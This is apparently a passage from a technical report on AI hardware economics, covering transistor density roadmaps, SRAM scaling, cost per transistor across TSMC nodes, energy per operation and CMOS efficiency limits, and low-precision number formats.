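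Smaller cells also tend to be slower, because the sheets inside them are narrower and carry less current. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* simulates a ring of 15 inverters, a standard test circuit, at A7, A5 and A3. Matching N2's speed at A7 required redesigning the gate to reduce stray capacitance. A5 also needed forksheet walls, and A3 needed silicon cut along different crystal directions for the two types of transistor. The simulations assume that all of these changes work together in production.

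If CFETs never become practical but nanosheets can still reach A7's dimensions, density would grow 1.05x a year and reach 1.9 times that of N2 in 2038, instead of 3.25 times.

### On-chip memory

Logic shares the die with SRAM, the fast memory that keeps data next to the arithmetic circuits, and SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the cell that stores one bit measured 0.021 square micrometres on both TSMC's N5 and N3E processes, and was 5% smaller on N3B.

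Reports differ on the size of TSMC's N2 SRAM cell. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives 0.0175 square micrometres, while LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports 0.021 from TSMC's conference paper. Both put the density of a complete memory block at about 38 megabits per square millimetre. According to LaPedus, TSMC could reach that density without a smaller cell because nanosheets have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, so 512 cells can share a wire that previously served 256, and the block needs less supporting circuitry. The trade journalist Lammers gives 32 megabits per square millimetre for N5, so SRAM blocks became 1.19 times denser from N5 to N2, while logic became 1.72 times denser on More Than Moore's list.

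Memory (SRAM) takes up a larger share of the chip as logic shrinks and memory does not. WikiChip Fuse calculated this share for a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM would take up 17.6% of the area on TSMC's N16 process, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3.

TSMC's figures for "chip density" assume a die that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which shrink slowly too. The gain for the whole die follows the same arithmetic as the cost-share rule:

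chip density gain = 1 / (0.5/logic gain + 0.3/SRAM gain + 0.2/analog gain)

If logic becomes 3.25 times denser by 2038 and nothing else improves, the density of the whole chip rises only 1.5x, or 1.03x a year. TechInsights expects CFETs to cut the size of the SRAM cell nearly in half, a one-time gain that would bring the whole-chip increase to about 2x, or 1.05x a year.

SRAM may shrink a little faster than it did in the N3 years. TSMC's 1.2x chip density for A14 requires memory and analog circuits together to become about 1.17 times denser. In imec's layouts, SRAM cells are 22% smaller at A10 than at A14. Designers can also move memory and analog circuits onto separate dies made with older processes, so that only logic uses the newest process.

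### Epoch's 2022 model of the limit

The roadmaps start from what engineers plan to build. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* started from the size of a silicon atom and estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. Epoch took 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that two variables explained 95% of the variation in their FP32 speed:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(number of cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size)

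Over the sample, the number of cores (a chip's parallel processing units) grew 1.29x a year, and process size (the node's nominal size in nanometres) fell by about 14% a year. Together, these trends imply that speed grew 1.34x a year, with cores accounting for four-fifths of the gain.

Epoch then set a limit for each variable. It assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nm, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and would probably stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, a chip of the same size could fit more cores only if each core had fewer transistors. For the minimum number of transistors per core, Epoch used the lowest seen in past GPUs, which was about 600,000 across all GPUs and 2.4 million among those used in machine learning.

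Epoch ran its model of GPU performance 1,000 times with different values for the physical limits. In the median run for top GPUs, transistors stopped shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing in 2033. Epoch expected performance to stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 FLOP/s.

Epoch also converted this ceiling to 10^22–10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming a chip lasts three years. That appears to be a mistake, because those figures are the total FLOP a single chip would perform in three years. For a chip priced at $10,000, the ceiling would be 10^18–10^19 FLOP per dollar.

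The weakest assumption in Epoch's model is that process size measures a physical length. Epoch knew that node names no longer did, but used them because it found that they had closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension. Since then, gate length has stopped at 12–14 nm while the names have kept shrinking. A5 and A3 are nominally 0.5 and 0.3 nm, below the floor that Epoch treated as a hard limit. In imec's roadmap, density is still rising five years after the model's median date for a plateau.

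Epoch also explicitly left out 3D stacking. AMD was selling processors with a memory die bonded on top in 2022, and its MI300X accelerator also uses bonded dies. TSMC plans to let customers stack one A14 die on another from 2029. In a 2021 estimate that Epoch cites, Veedrac thought density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking worked well. More Than Moore does not count bonding dies as an increase in density, because each die's own density stays the same. Like adding dies side by side, stacking can take a chip past Epoch's ceiling without making its transistors cheaper.

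The model also assumes chips of roughly constant size. Nvidia's GB300 has two full-size dies, but its FP32 speed is a little under the 10^14 FLOP/s at the bottom of Epoch's range. From the P100 to the GB300, FP32 speed rose only 1.26x a year, slower than the trend in Epoch's sample, because Nvidia shifted to shorter number formats, which Epoch's data left out. FP32 speed may well level off around 2030, but Nvidia's design choices are a more likely cause than atomic limits on transistor size.

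## Cost per transistor at the leading edge

A denser process makes transistors cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than density. Transistors reliably got cheaper with each generation until 28 nm, which TSMC took into volume production around 2012. Analysts disagree about how the cost per transistor has changed since then, and N2 may be the first node at which it clearly rose. The direct effect on AI buyers is small because logic dies are a small part of what they pay for.

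The calculation needs three numbers:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (good dies per wafer × transistors per die)

A wafer, which Epoch AI prices at $17,000, gives about 39 good B200 dies. Nvidia counts 104 billion transistors on each die, so a billion transistors cost about $4.20. Epoch AI thinks the yield could be between 40% and 70%. A billion transistors would cost $6.30 at a 40% yield and $3.60 at 70%.

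The formula leaves out design costs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites an estimate of $725 million to develop a 2 nm chip, though that probably covers a family of products. Spread over five million units, roughly what Epoch assumes for Blackwell, this cost would add $145 to each chip, compared with $900 for the B200's two dies. A company selling 100,000 chips would have to recover $7,250 on each.

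### Why wafers cost more

Tom's Hardware lists rumoured wafer prices: $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014, $10,000 for N7 in 2018, $16,000 for N5 in 2020 and $30,000 for N2 in 2025. All such figures come from press reports or analysts' estimates. TSMC told Reuters that it does not comment on pricing, according to CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027*. Prices also vary by customer, and Apple, the largest buyer, probably pays less than others.

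Much of the increase comes from the cost of the factory, or fab. Equipment accounts for about 80% of a fab's initial cost, and the most expensive machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns, cost around $200 million each. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, counted about 25 EUV layers in TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3B, almost double the number in N5. TSMC cut that to 19 in N3E by relaxing some dimensions. Patel and Ahmad estimated from TSMC's spending plans in Arizona that a fab cost 38–55% more per unit of capacity at N3 than at N5.

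In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. Spread over five years of full output, that is about $5,300 a wafer at N5 and $9,300–10,000 at N2. Capital therefore explains roughly a third of the rumoured $14,000 rise in wafer price. The rest has to come from materials, extra processing and TSMC's margin.

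Chipmakers used to limit the cost of a new node by reusing machines from the previous one. Bajarin puts the reuse rate at 60–70% in the last major transition and expects it to fall sharply at the newest nodes, because nanosheets and backside power make much of the installed equipment obsolete. Backside power also requires more processing for every wafer. After building the transistors, the factory bonds the wafer face-down to a blank one, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometres and adds a second set of metal wires on the exposed side.

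High-NA EUV, the next generation of lithography machines, will cost even more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, plans to adopt them in 2030, when he expects them to be cheap enough for volume production, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

Wafer prices were still rising in late 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that TSMC plans to raise base prices by 5–10% in 2027 and add a further 10–15% on high-performance computing orders that exceed a customer's forecast. By November, some Taiwanese chip designers expected increases of 10% to more than 20% from TSMC and its competitors, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

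### From N3 to N2

N2 fits about 15% more transistors than N3 into the same area of a typical mixed die. Two reports from 2025 give very different wafer price increases. PhoneArena traces the higher one to EE Times, which put N2 wafers at $30,000 and N3 wafers at $20,000. At those prices, each transistor costs 30% more on N2 (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30). A later report from Taiwan put the wafer price increase at only 10–20%, which would multiply the cost per transistor by 0.96 to 1.04, no change within the error of the data.

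The two reports may agree on the price of N2 wafers. The later one put N3 wafers at $25,000–27,000, and a 10–20% increase from there also gives about $30,000. The change in cost per transistor therefore depends on the price of N3. Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000, with a range of $17,000–22,000. Its data also show that TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers in 2025 was about $25.6 billion, which, with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.185 million wafers shipped, gives an average of $21,600 per wafer. If N3 wafers cost that much and N2 wafers cost $30,000, a transistor costs about 21% more on N2.

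The gap in cost per transistor between N2 and N3 may narrow because N3 becomes more expensive. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites a report that TSMC would raise N3 prices by as much as 15% in the second half of 2026. If it raised them by the full 15% and N2 stayed at $30,000 per wafer, N2 transistors would cost only 5% more than N3 transistors.

The table applies the same division to neighbouring nodes, using reported prices and density for the whole die unless noted.

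| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E, typical design | about +35% | 1.3x | +4% |
| N5 to N3E, densest logic | about +35% | 1.56x | −13% |
| N3 to N2, first report | +50% | 1.15x | +30% |
| N3 to N2, later report | +10–20% | 1.15x | −4% to +4% |
| N2 to A16, rumoured | +50% | 1.07–1.10x | +36–40% |

The A16 row is the least reliable because it rests on a China Times report of "up to $45,000" for nodes beyond N2, which Tom's Hardware took to mean A16. For A14, TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a chip density close to 20% above N2's. If N2 wafers cost $30,000, A14 transistors will be cheaper than N2's only if an A14 wafer costs less than about $36,000.

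### Whether transistors still get cheaper

The best-known claim that transistors are no longer getting cheaper comes from Milind Shah of Google. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a chart he showed at IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology, of the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28 nm. Shah concluded that each generation cut the cost per transistor by 30% until 28 nm, and that the cost has been flat or slightly rising since. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, had reached the same conclusion in 2014. His company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors, which gives him a commercial interest in the claim that Google does not have.

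PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* argues that consumer products contradict the claim in its headline. Nvidia's GK104 graphics chip of 2012 had 3.5 billion transistors and the comparable AD104 a decade later has 35 billion, yet graphics cards do not cost ten times as much. Retail prices are weak evidence because they also cover memory, assembly and Nvidia's margin, but wafer prices, which are better evidence, support the same conclusion. The two dies are almost the same size, about 294 square millimetres, so at equal yield a wafer holds ten times as many transistors. The rumoured wafer price rose only 5.3x between 28 nm and N5, so cost per transistor fell by almost half, and by more after inflation. For cost per transistor to stay flat, an N5 wafer would have had to cost $30,000, nearly twice the highest reported price. Shah may have assumed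 higher wafer prices, or gates packed less tightly than on a GPU.

TechInsights' cost model, presented on SemiWiki, falls between the two. It projects that logic transistors will keep getting modestly cheaper, except at 2 nm, where TSMC's first nanosheet process shrinks the cell only a little, and at the first CFET node, which imec now places around 2033. In both cases, costs resume their fall at the following node. The cost per SRAM transistor drifts upward because the cells barely shrink, though it drops once when CFETs arrive. The transistors that drive signals on and off the chip cost the most, even on a cheap 16 nm wafer, because they are so large.

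Bajarin is the most pessimistic. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. He thinks the cost was roughly flat through N3E and began rising at N2. He is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact dollar figures, which seems right. The rumoured wafer prices and the density gains in the table imply a rise of about 1.7x from N5 to A16, somewhat less than his 2x. The 1.7x figure is very sensitive to the A16 wafer price. At $36,000 per wafer instead of $45,000, the rise would be 1.4x, which would take his $5.40 to about $7.50.

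Most of the long-run dispute disappears when costs are adjusted for inflation. From N7 in 2018 to N2 in 2025, the rumoured wafer price tripled and logic density rose 2.2x on More Than Moore's list. The cost of a logic transistor therefore rose 37%, while US consumer prices rose about 28%, so the real cost was close to flat. At the old rate of 0.7x per generation, it would have fallen by well over half in those three steps. The evidence indicates that the decline ended somewhere between N7 and N3. Whether it has reversed depends on a few prices that nobody outside TSMC and its customers can verify.

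### What TSMC spends and what it charges

Buyers can pay more per transistor even as transistors become cheaper to make. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so an average wafer cost it about a third of the selling price. PhoneArena reports that the company's target a year earlier was 53%. If a wafer's production cost stays the same, raising the margin from 53% to 67.7% requires a 45% price increase.

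The age of a process matters as much. Early in a node's life, yields are low, the machines are new and the fab is not yet full. TSMC expected the N2 launch to take 3–4 points off its company-wide gross margin in the second half of 2026. N2 made up 8% of sales in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). If N2 cost the company 3–4 points in that quarter, N2's gross margin was about 20–32%, compared with about 70% for everything else. A $30,000 wafer would then have cost $20,000–24,000 to make, compared with about $10,000 at the company's average margin.

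Manufacturing cost could therefore fall by half over the life of a node without any new technology. A new node at launch will always look expensive next to an old one at maturity, which probably explains some of the disagreement about N2. For this reason, TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) models manufacturing cost, launch price and the age of each fab separately, and projects wafer prices quarter by quarter to 2035.

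Buyers have not yet received the benefit. TrendForce (2025) reported forecasts that TSMC would raise advanced-node prices by 3–10% in 2026, including on processes several years old. N5 wafers cost a rumoured $16,000 at launch, and Epoch's median for 2024–25 is $17,500.

### Ways to make transistors cheaper

**Smaller dies.** Large dies waste silicon, because one flaw can ruin the whole die. Engineers often estimate yield with a negative binomial model, which *Floorplet* (2023), a method for arranging the parts of a multi-die chip, also uses:

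yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A is the die's area, D is the number of defects per unit area, and α describes how much the defects cluster. With α = 3, a 60% yield on the B200's 800 mm² dies implies about 0.07 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 400 mm² dies would yield 77%, and each good square millimetre would cost 22% less. Dies of 200 mm² would yield 87% and reduce that cost by 31%. Perfect yield would reduce it by 40%.

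Splitting a chip into separate dies, called chiplets, also lets designers choose a process for each. The case for this is strongest for SRAM. From N5 to N2, memory blocks became 1.19 times denser while the wafer price rose 1.7–1.9x, so a bit of SRAM costs about 45–60% more on N2. Leaving the SRAM on N5 avoids this increase. SemiWiki cites a 2021 paper, written with the chip-design software company Synopsys, that found chiplets could halve the cost of a large chip even after the cost of extra packaging. The saving from chiplets happens only once, and TechInsights treats it that way.

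AI accelerators gain less from chiplets than that paper suggests. Signals between dies take more energy than signals within one, and the circuits that send them take up area. Packaging also made up 15% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 13% for the logic dies. On the B200, failed packages alone cost more than the logic dies. Nvidia split the B200 into two dies mainly to get past the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and each die is still about that large.

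TSMC improves each process for years after launch. N4, a refinement of N5, uses fewer masks and takes 6% less area, so each wafer costs TSMC less to make and holds more chips. N3E costs less to make than N3B because it needs six fewer EUV layers, though its logic is slightly less dense. Apart from the early rise in yield, such gains are a few per cent at a time.

Once TSMC has written off its N5 equipment, each N5 wafer costs $5,300 less to make. In a slack market, that should make N5 the cheapest source of transistors well into the 2030s. In 2026, however, TSMC was converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers, and Nikkei reported price increases of up to 10% even for 28 nm. Older nodes also use more energy per operation, which costs AI buyers more than they save on silicon.

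### The effect on the cost of a system

The cost-share rule works for rising prices too. If a part with share s becomes k times as expensive, the system's cost is multiplied by 1 − s + s × k. Logic dies are about 1% of the all-in cost of a Blackwell system. For the same number of transistors, a 30% rise in cost per transistor, the worst case for N3 to N2, therefore adds about 0.3% to the system's cost, and Bajarin's doubling from N5 to A16 adds about 1%.

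Those figures assume that Nvidia passes on only its extra cost. If it kept its gross margin, which Epoch AI puts at about 80% at the chip level, $900 of additional silicon would add $4,500 to the price of a B200. That is 5.5% of an all-in cost of $82,000, but still less than 1% a year when spread over three process generations.

Silicon's share of the all-in cost will not stay at 1%, because designers keep adding transistors. If a future system had ten times as many, each costing twice as much, the all-in cost would rise 1.19x with silicon priced at cost and roughly double with silicon priced at Nvidia's usual margin. Ten times the transistors for twice the money would still be worthwhile if the buyer could power and cool them. If each transistor used as much energy as before, the system would draw about ten times the power. Power and cooling equipment is a third of the all-in cost, so scaling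 it up tenfold would by itself make the system four times as expensive.

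## Energy per operation and FLOP per watt

A system with ten times the transistors is affordable only if each transistor uses far less energy than today's. AI accelerators have gained about 1.4x a year in FLOP per joule, but TSMC's next full process node will contribute at most 1.13x a year. The rest of the gain has to come from shorter number formats and better chip design.

### Why voltage stopped falling

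Chips use CMOS circuits, which pair n-type and p-type transistors so that current flows mainly when something switches. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, consisting of the next transistor's gate and the wire that leads to it. One full cycle of charging and discharging turns this much energy into heat:

energy = C × V²

C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Halving the capacitance halves the energy, while halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

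In 1974 Robert Dennard showed that if a chipmaker shrinks every length and the voltage by the same factor k, each switch takes 1/k³ as much energy, because capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k². The same area then holds k² times as many transistors, each switching k times as fast, so a square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. For about thirty years this let engineers make chips denser and faster without running into a power limit they could not design around.

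In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained why supply voltage had stopped falling in step with feature size. Voltage had fallen this way from the mid-1990s until it reached about 1.3 volts at the 130 nm generation, after which it barely moved. Lowering the supply voltage slows the chip down unless the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, is lowered too. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that are off. Below the threshold, current falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts, a figure that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can therefore increase leakage up to about tenfold.

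Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The drop from 1.3 volts, over more than two decades, has cut energy per switch by a factor of 3.4. If voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts energy per switch only by a factor of k, while k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Heat per square millimetre therefore rises by a factor of k even if the clock speed stays the same.

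Heat therefore limits how many transistors can run at once. Ho and colleagues take 10% as a typical share of transistors that switch in any clock cycle. If all 80 billion transistors on an H100 switched at once, the chip would draw about 7 kilowatts instead of 700 watts. Hardavellas (2012) proposed filling "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay off at any given time, with specialized cores that power up only for the tasks they suit. Spreading work over many slower cores also helps, because slower circuits can use a lower voltage. But the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that processors with many cores would also reach a power limit within a few years.

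### Arithmetic is cheaper than moving data

Most discussions of energy per operation go back to Horowitz's *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014), which argued that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on performance. Its figures were for a 45 nm process. Google published 7 nm figures in 2021, and *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) still uses them.

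| Operation | 45 nm, picojoules | 7 nm, picojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | | 0.07 |
| BF16 multiplication | | 0.21 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from on-chip memory | 10–100, depending on size | 7.5 (8 kilobytes) |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | | 350 |
| Reading 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 |

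The energy used by arithmetic fell about threefold between the two processes, while the energy of reading ordinary off-chip memory hardly fell. A 64-bit read from HBM delivers four BF16 numbers at 88 picojoules each, about 420 times the energy of a BF16 multiplication. Reading a number from even the small on-chip memory takes nine times as much energy as multiplying it.

A memory access takes more energy than an arithmetic operation mostly because the data travels farther. A wire's capacitance grows with its length, and long wires also need repeaters and drivers. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) estimates that a memory access takes 200 to 1,000 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation and extrapolates to 3,000 times by 2030. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix, which stands to gain if computation moves into memory. The ratio also compares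 a 64-bit read with a single operation, whereas an accelerator reads a number once and uses it many times.

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, can read 7.3 trillion bytes per second from HBM and perform 4,614 trillion FP8 operations per second. A program must therefore reuse data enough to perform about 630 operations per byte read, or the arithmetic circuits will be idle part of the time. At 250–350 picojoules per 64-bit read, memory traffic at full speed would take 230–320 watts, a substantial part of the chip's power.

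*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that the logic for one multiply-and-add uses 0.1–5 picojoules and that a whole system uses 10–100 picojoules per operation. The upper part of the system-level range looks too high for AI accelerators. An H100 at its peak FP16 speed uses 1.4 picojoules per multiply-and-add, and at 30% of peak it would use about 5 even if it still drew full power. Servers, networking and cooling might raise that to 10.

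### The measured trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit formats doubles about every two years for leading GPUs and TPUs. At the time, Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt and the H100 reached 1.4 × 10^12. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found a doubling time of 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs, but that figure was for FP32, which chip designers were neglecting.

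*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak FLOP/s per watt of Google's TPUs rose 29.3x between 2017 and 2025, or 1.53x a year. That figure compares BF16 on the oldest chip with FP8 on the newest, Ironwood. Ironwood runs FP8 twice as fast as BF16, so the gain in BF16 is 14.7x, or 1.40x a year, the same as Epoch's figure.

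Peak efficiency rose only 6% from TPU v4 in 2021 to TPU v5p in 2023, then 5.6x to Ironwood two years later, with a factor of two coming from FP8. In real use, the gain from TPU v5p to Ironwood was smaller. Google Cloud measured 3.7x lower carbon emissions per FLOP in January 2026, and Jouppi and colleagues give about the same ratio for emissions from electricity alone, which track energy per FLOP. Peak figures therefore overstated the gain by about half.

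| Series | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, 1946–2000 | Computers of all kinds | 1.59x |
| Koomey's law, after 2000 | Computers of all kinds | 1.29x |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning GPUs, FP32 | 1.26x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading accelerators, 16-bit | 1.40x |
| Jouppi and colleagues, 2017–2025 | TPUs, BF16 | 1.40x |
| TSMC, N2 to A14 | Logic at the same speed | up to 1.13x |

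The last row comes from TSMC's claim that A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. At the full 30%, an operation would take 0.7 times the energy, making A14 1.43x as efficient as N2 over the three years from 2025 to 2028. A customer who uses A14 to run faster instead would get at most 15% more speed for the same power, or 1.05x a year.

These savings apply to logic and don't reduce the energy needed to read HBM. If logic used half of a system's power, cutting logic power by 30% would improve efficiency 1.18x, or 1.06x a year. A14 also fits about 1.2 times as much logic into the same area, so its heat per square millimetre falls only if the power saving exceeds about 17%. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi's *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* plots switching energy and power density since the 1980s, and finds that energy per switch is improving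 more slowly than it used to while power density is still rising.

### How far CMOS can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the most efficient CMOS processor that physics and plausible engineering would allow. They chose FP4 because short formats take the least energy, and split the energy of one operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (c × L × N × V²)

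Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N is the number of transistors switched (and also the number of wires charged) per operation, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The formula leaves out leakage, which was calculated to be small compared with the rest in most cases.

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, joules | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 | Physical minimum plus a margin for reliability |
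| N | 30 | 3,000 | A 300-transistor multiplier with 10% switching, up to ten times the circuitry with all of it switching |
| c, farads per metre | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 | A tenth of today's value, up to today's |
| L, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 | Five times the gate pitch |
| V, volts | 0.1 | 0.6 | Laboratory circuits, up to the IRDS projection |

If every range is set to its middle value (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues instead randomly sampled the ranges many times, allowing for some correlation between them, and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. This is lower than the middle values imply because in most samples one of the two energies is much larger than the other.

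To compare the CMOS limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the bit width, so an FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. On that assumption, they estimated that CMOS could become 207x more efficient than the H100. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so their summary gives a range of 50x to 1,000x. If efficiency grows 1.4x a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach a 50x gain by 2034, 207x by 2038 and 1,000x by 2043.

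Converting between formats adds further uncertainty, because real chips gain less from short formats than the square rule predicts. Nvidia's GB300 runs FP4 about six times as fast as FP16, while the rule predicts sixteen times. Its distance from the limit is therefore more than 2.5 times larger when measured in FP4 than in FP16.

The wire estimate is a better reason for doubt, in the opposite direction. The low end of L assumes a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, whereas imec's roadmap still has 39 nm in 2038. The IRDS projects a pitch of 38 nm in 2037, a voltage of 0.6 volts and no reduction in wire capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would limit efficiency to about 2.4 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, only 11 times the H100's converted figure. Efficiency growing 1.4x a year would reach that limit in about 2029. Exceeding it would take chips that switch far fewer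 wires per operation, or changes in voltage and materials that are on no current roadmap. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) also describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching practical limits, while making the case for an alternative.

Ironwood has achieved a small part of the 207x efficiency gain over the H100 in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts Ironwood's power at roughly 600 watts, which would make it 2.7 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit formats. The power ratios that Jouppi and colleagues report imply about 950 watts, if TPU v2 had a rating of 280 watts, which would make Ironwood 1.7 times as efficient. A further gain of between 77x and 122x would remain.

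The Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit, is far below any of these energies. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If an FP4 operation switched 300 transistors and each erased one bit at this limit, it would use 1/250 of the energy in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Real transistors need a margin above the limit so that random thermal motion does not flip them. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of turning it into heat, could in principle go below the limit, but Ho and colleagues left them out.

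### What efficiency is worth in dollars

Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 drawing 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price of $30,000. The same calculation for a Blackwell chip should include the power used by its share of the server, network and cooling. Bernstein's totals of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack imply about 5,900 racks, or 427,000 chips, per gigawatt, which is 2.3 kilowatts of site power per chip. Dividing by Epoch's ratio of 1.14, which accounts for cooling and other overheads, leaves about 2.05 kilowatts for the computers.

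At an average load of 71% and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for five years costs about $6,100, or 7% of the $82,000 all-in cost. At full load and 15 cents, it costs $15,400, or 19%.

If a new chip did the same work on half the power, the buyer would save about $3,000 on electricity, out of an all-in cost of $88,000, and cost per FLOP would improve only 1.04x. If the site also needed half as much power and cooling equipment, which accounts for about $27,000 of the all-in cost, the gain would be 1.23x.

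Efficiency matters more over a decade than in any one generation, because it limits how much cheaper chips can improve price-performance. If energy per FLOP stopped falling, a buyer would still pay for the same power equipment and electricity, about $33,000 of the $88,000 total cost. Price-performance could then improve by only 2.7x, even if accelerators, networks and buildings were free.

An operator with a fixed grid connection cannot add compute by buying more chips once its site is using all the available power. Replacing its hardware after five years would raise its compute 5.4x if efficiency grew 1.4x a year, but only 1.8x if the gains came solely from the manufacturing process at TSMC's best-case rate. Jouppi and colleagues write that performance per watt now matters more than performance per total cost of ownership, because electricity for new data centres has become hard to secure.

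## Lower-precision arithmetic and its floor

Shorter number formats have sped up AI chips more than anything else, and they are the source of growth closest to running out. In Dally's breakdown, they account for a 32-fold gain in twelve years, or 1.33x a year. Nvidia's current chips run fastest on 4-bit numbers, while much of the industry still trains in 8 bits. Switching to 4 bits would probably bring a further gain of 1.2x to 1.7x. Results below 4 bits are much weaker, and no format can be shorter than one bit.

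### What the bits do

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, a few hold an exponent that sets the overall size, and the rest hold a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant subtracted from the stored exponent to allow negative exponents. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more fraction bits space its values more finely. FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits, one fraction bit and a bias of 1, so 6 is 1.5 × 2^(3−1). Its lowest exponent is reserved for 0 and 0.5, and the format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

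To multiply two such numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions, each with its leading 1. As in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one fraction is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. Memory traffic grows only in proportion to the total number of bits.

| Format | Sign + exponent + fraction bits | Digit products per multiplication | Bits to move per number |
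|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 576 | 32 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 121 | 16 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 64 | 16 |
| FP8 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 16 | 8 |
| FP4 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 |

Going from FP32 to FP4 reduces the number of digit products 144-fold but reduces data traffic only eightfold. Real circuits also save less than the square rule predicts. In Google's 7 nm figures, an FP32 multiplication takes 6 times as much energy as a BF16 one, compared with the 9 times that the rule predicts.

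Short formats therefore increase memory's share of energy use. If the square rule held down to 4 bits, fetching a 4-bit number from HBM would take about 1,700 times as much energy as multiplying it, up from 420 times for a BF16 number.

### From FP32 to FP4, chip by chip

Each row of the table gives a chip's peak speed, excluding gains from sparsity, in the shortest floating-point format it runs fast. The early figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

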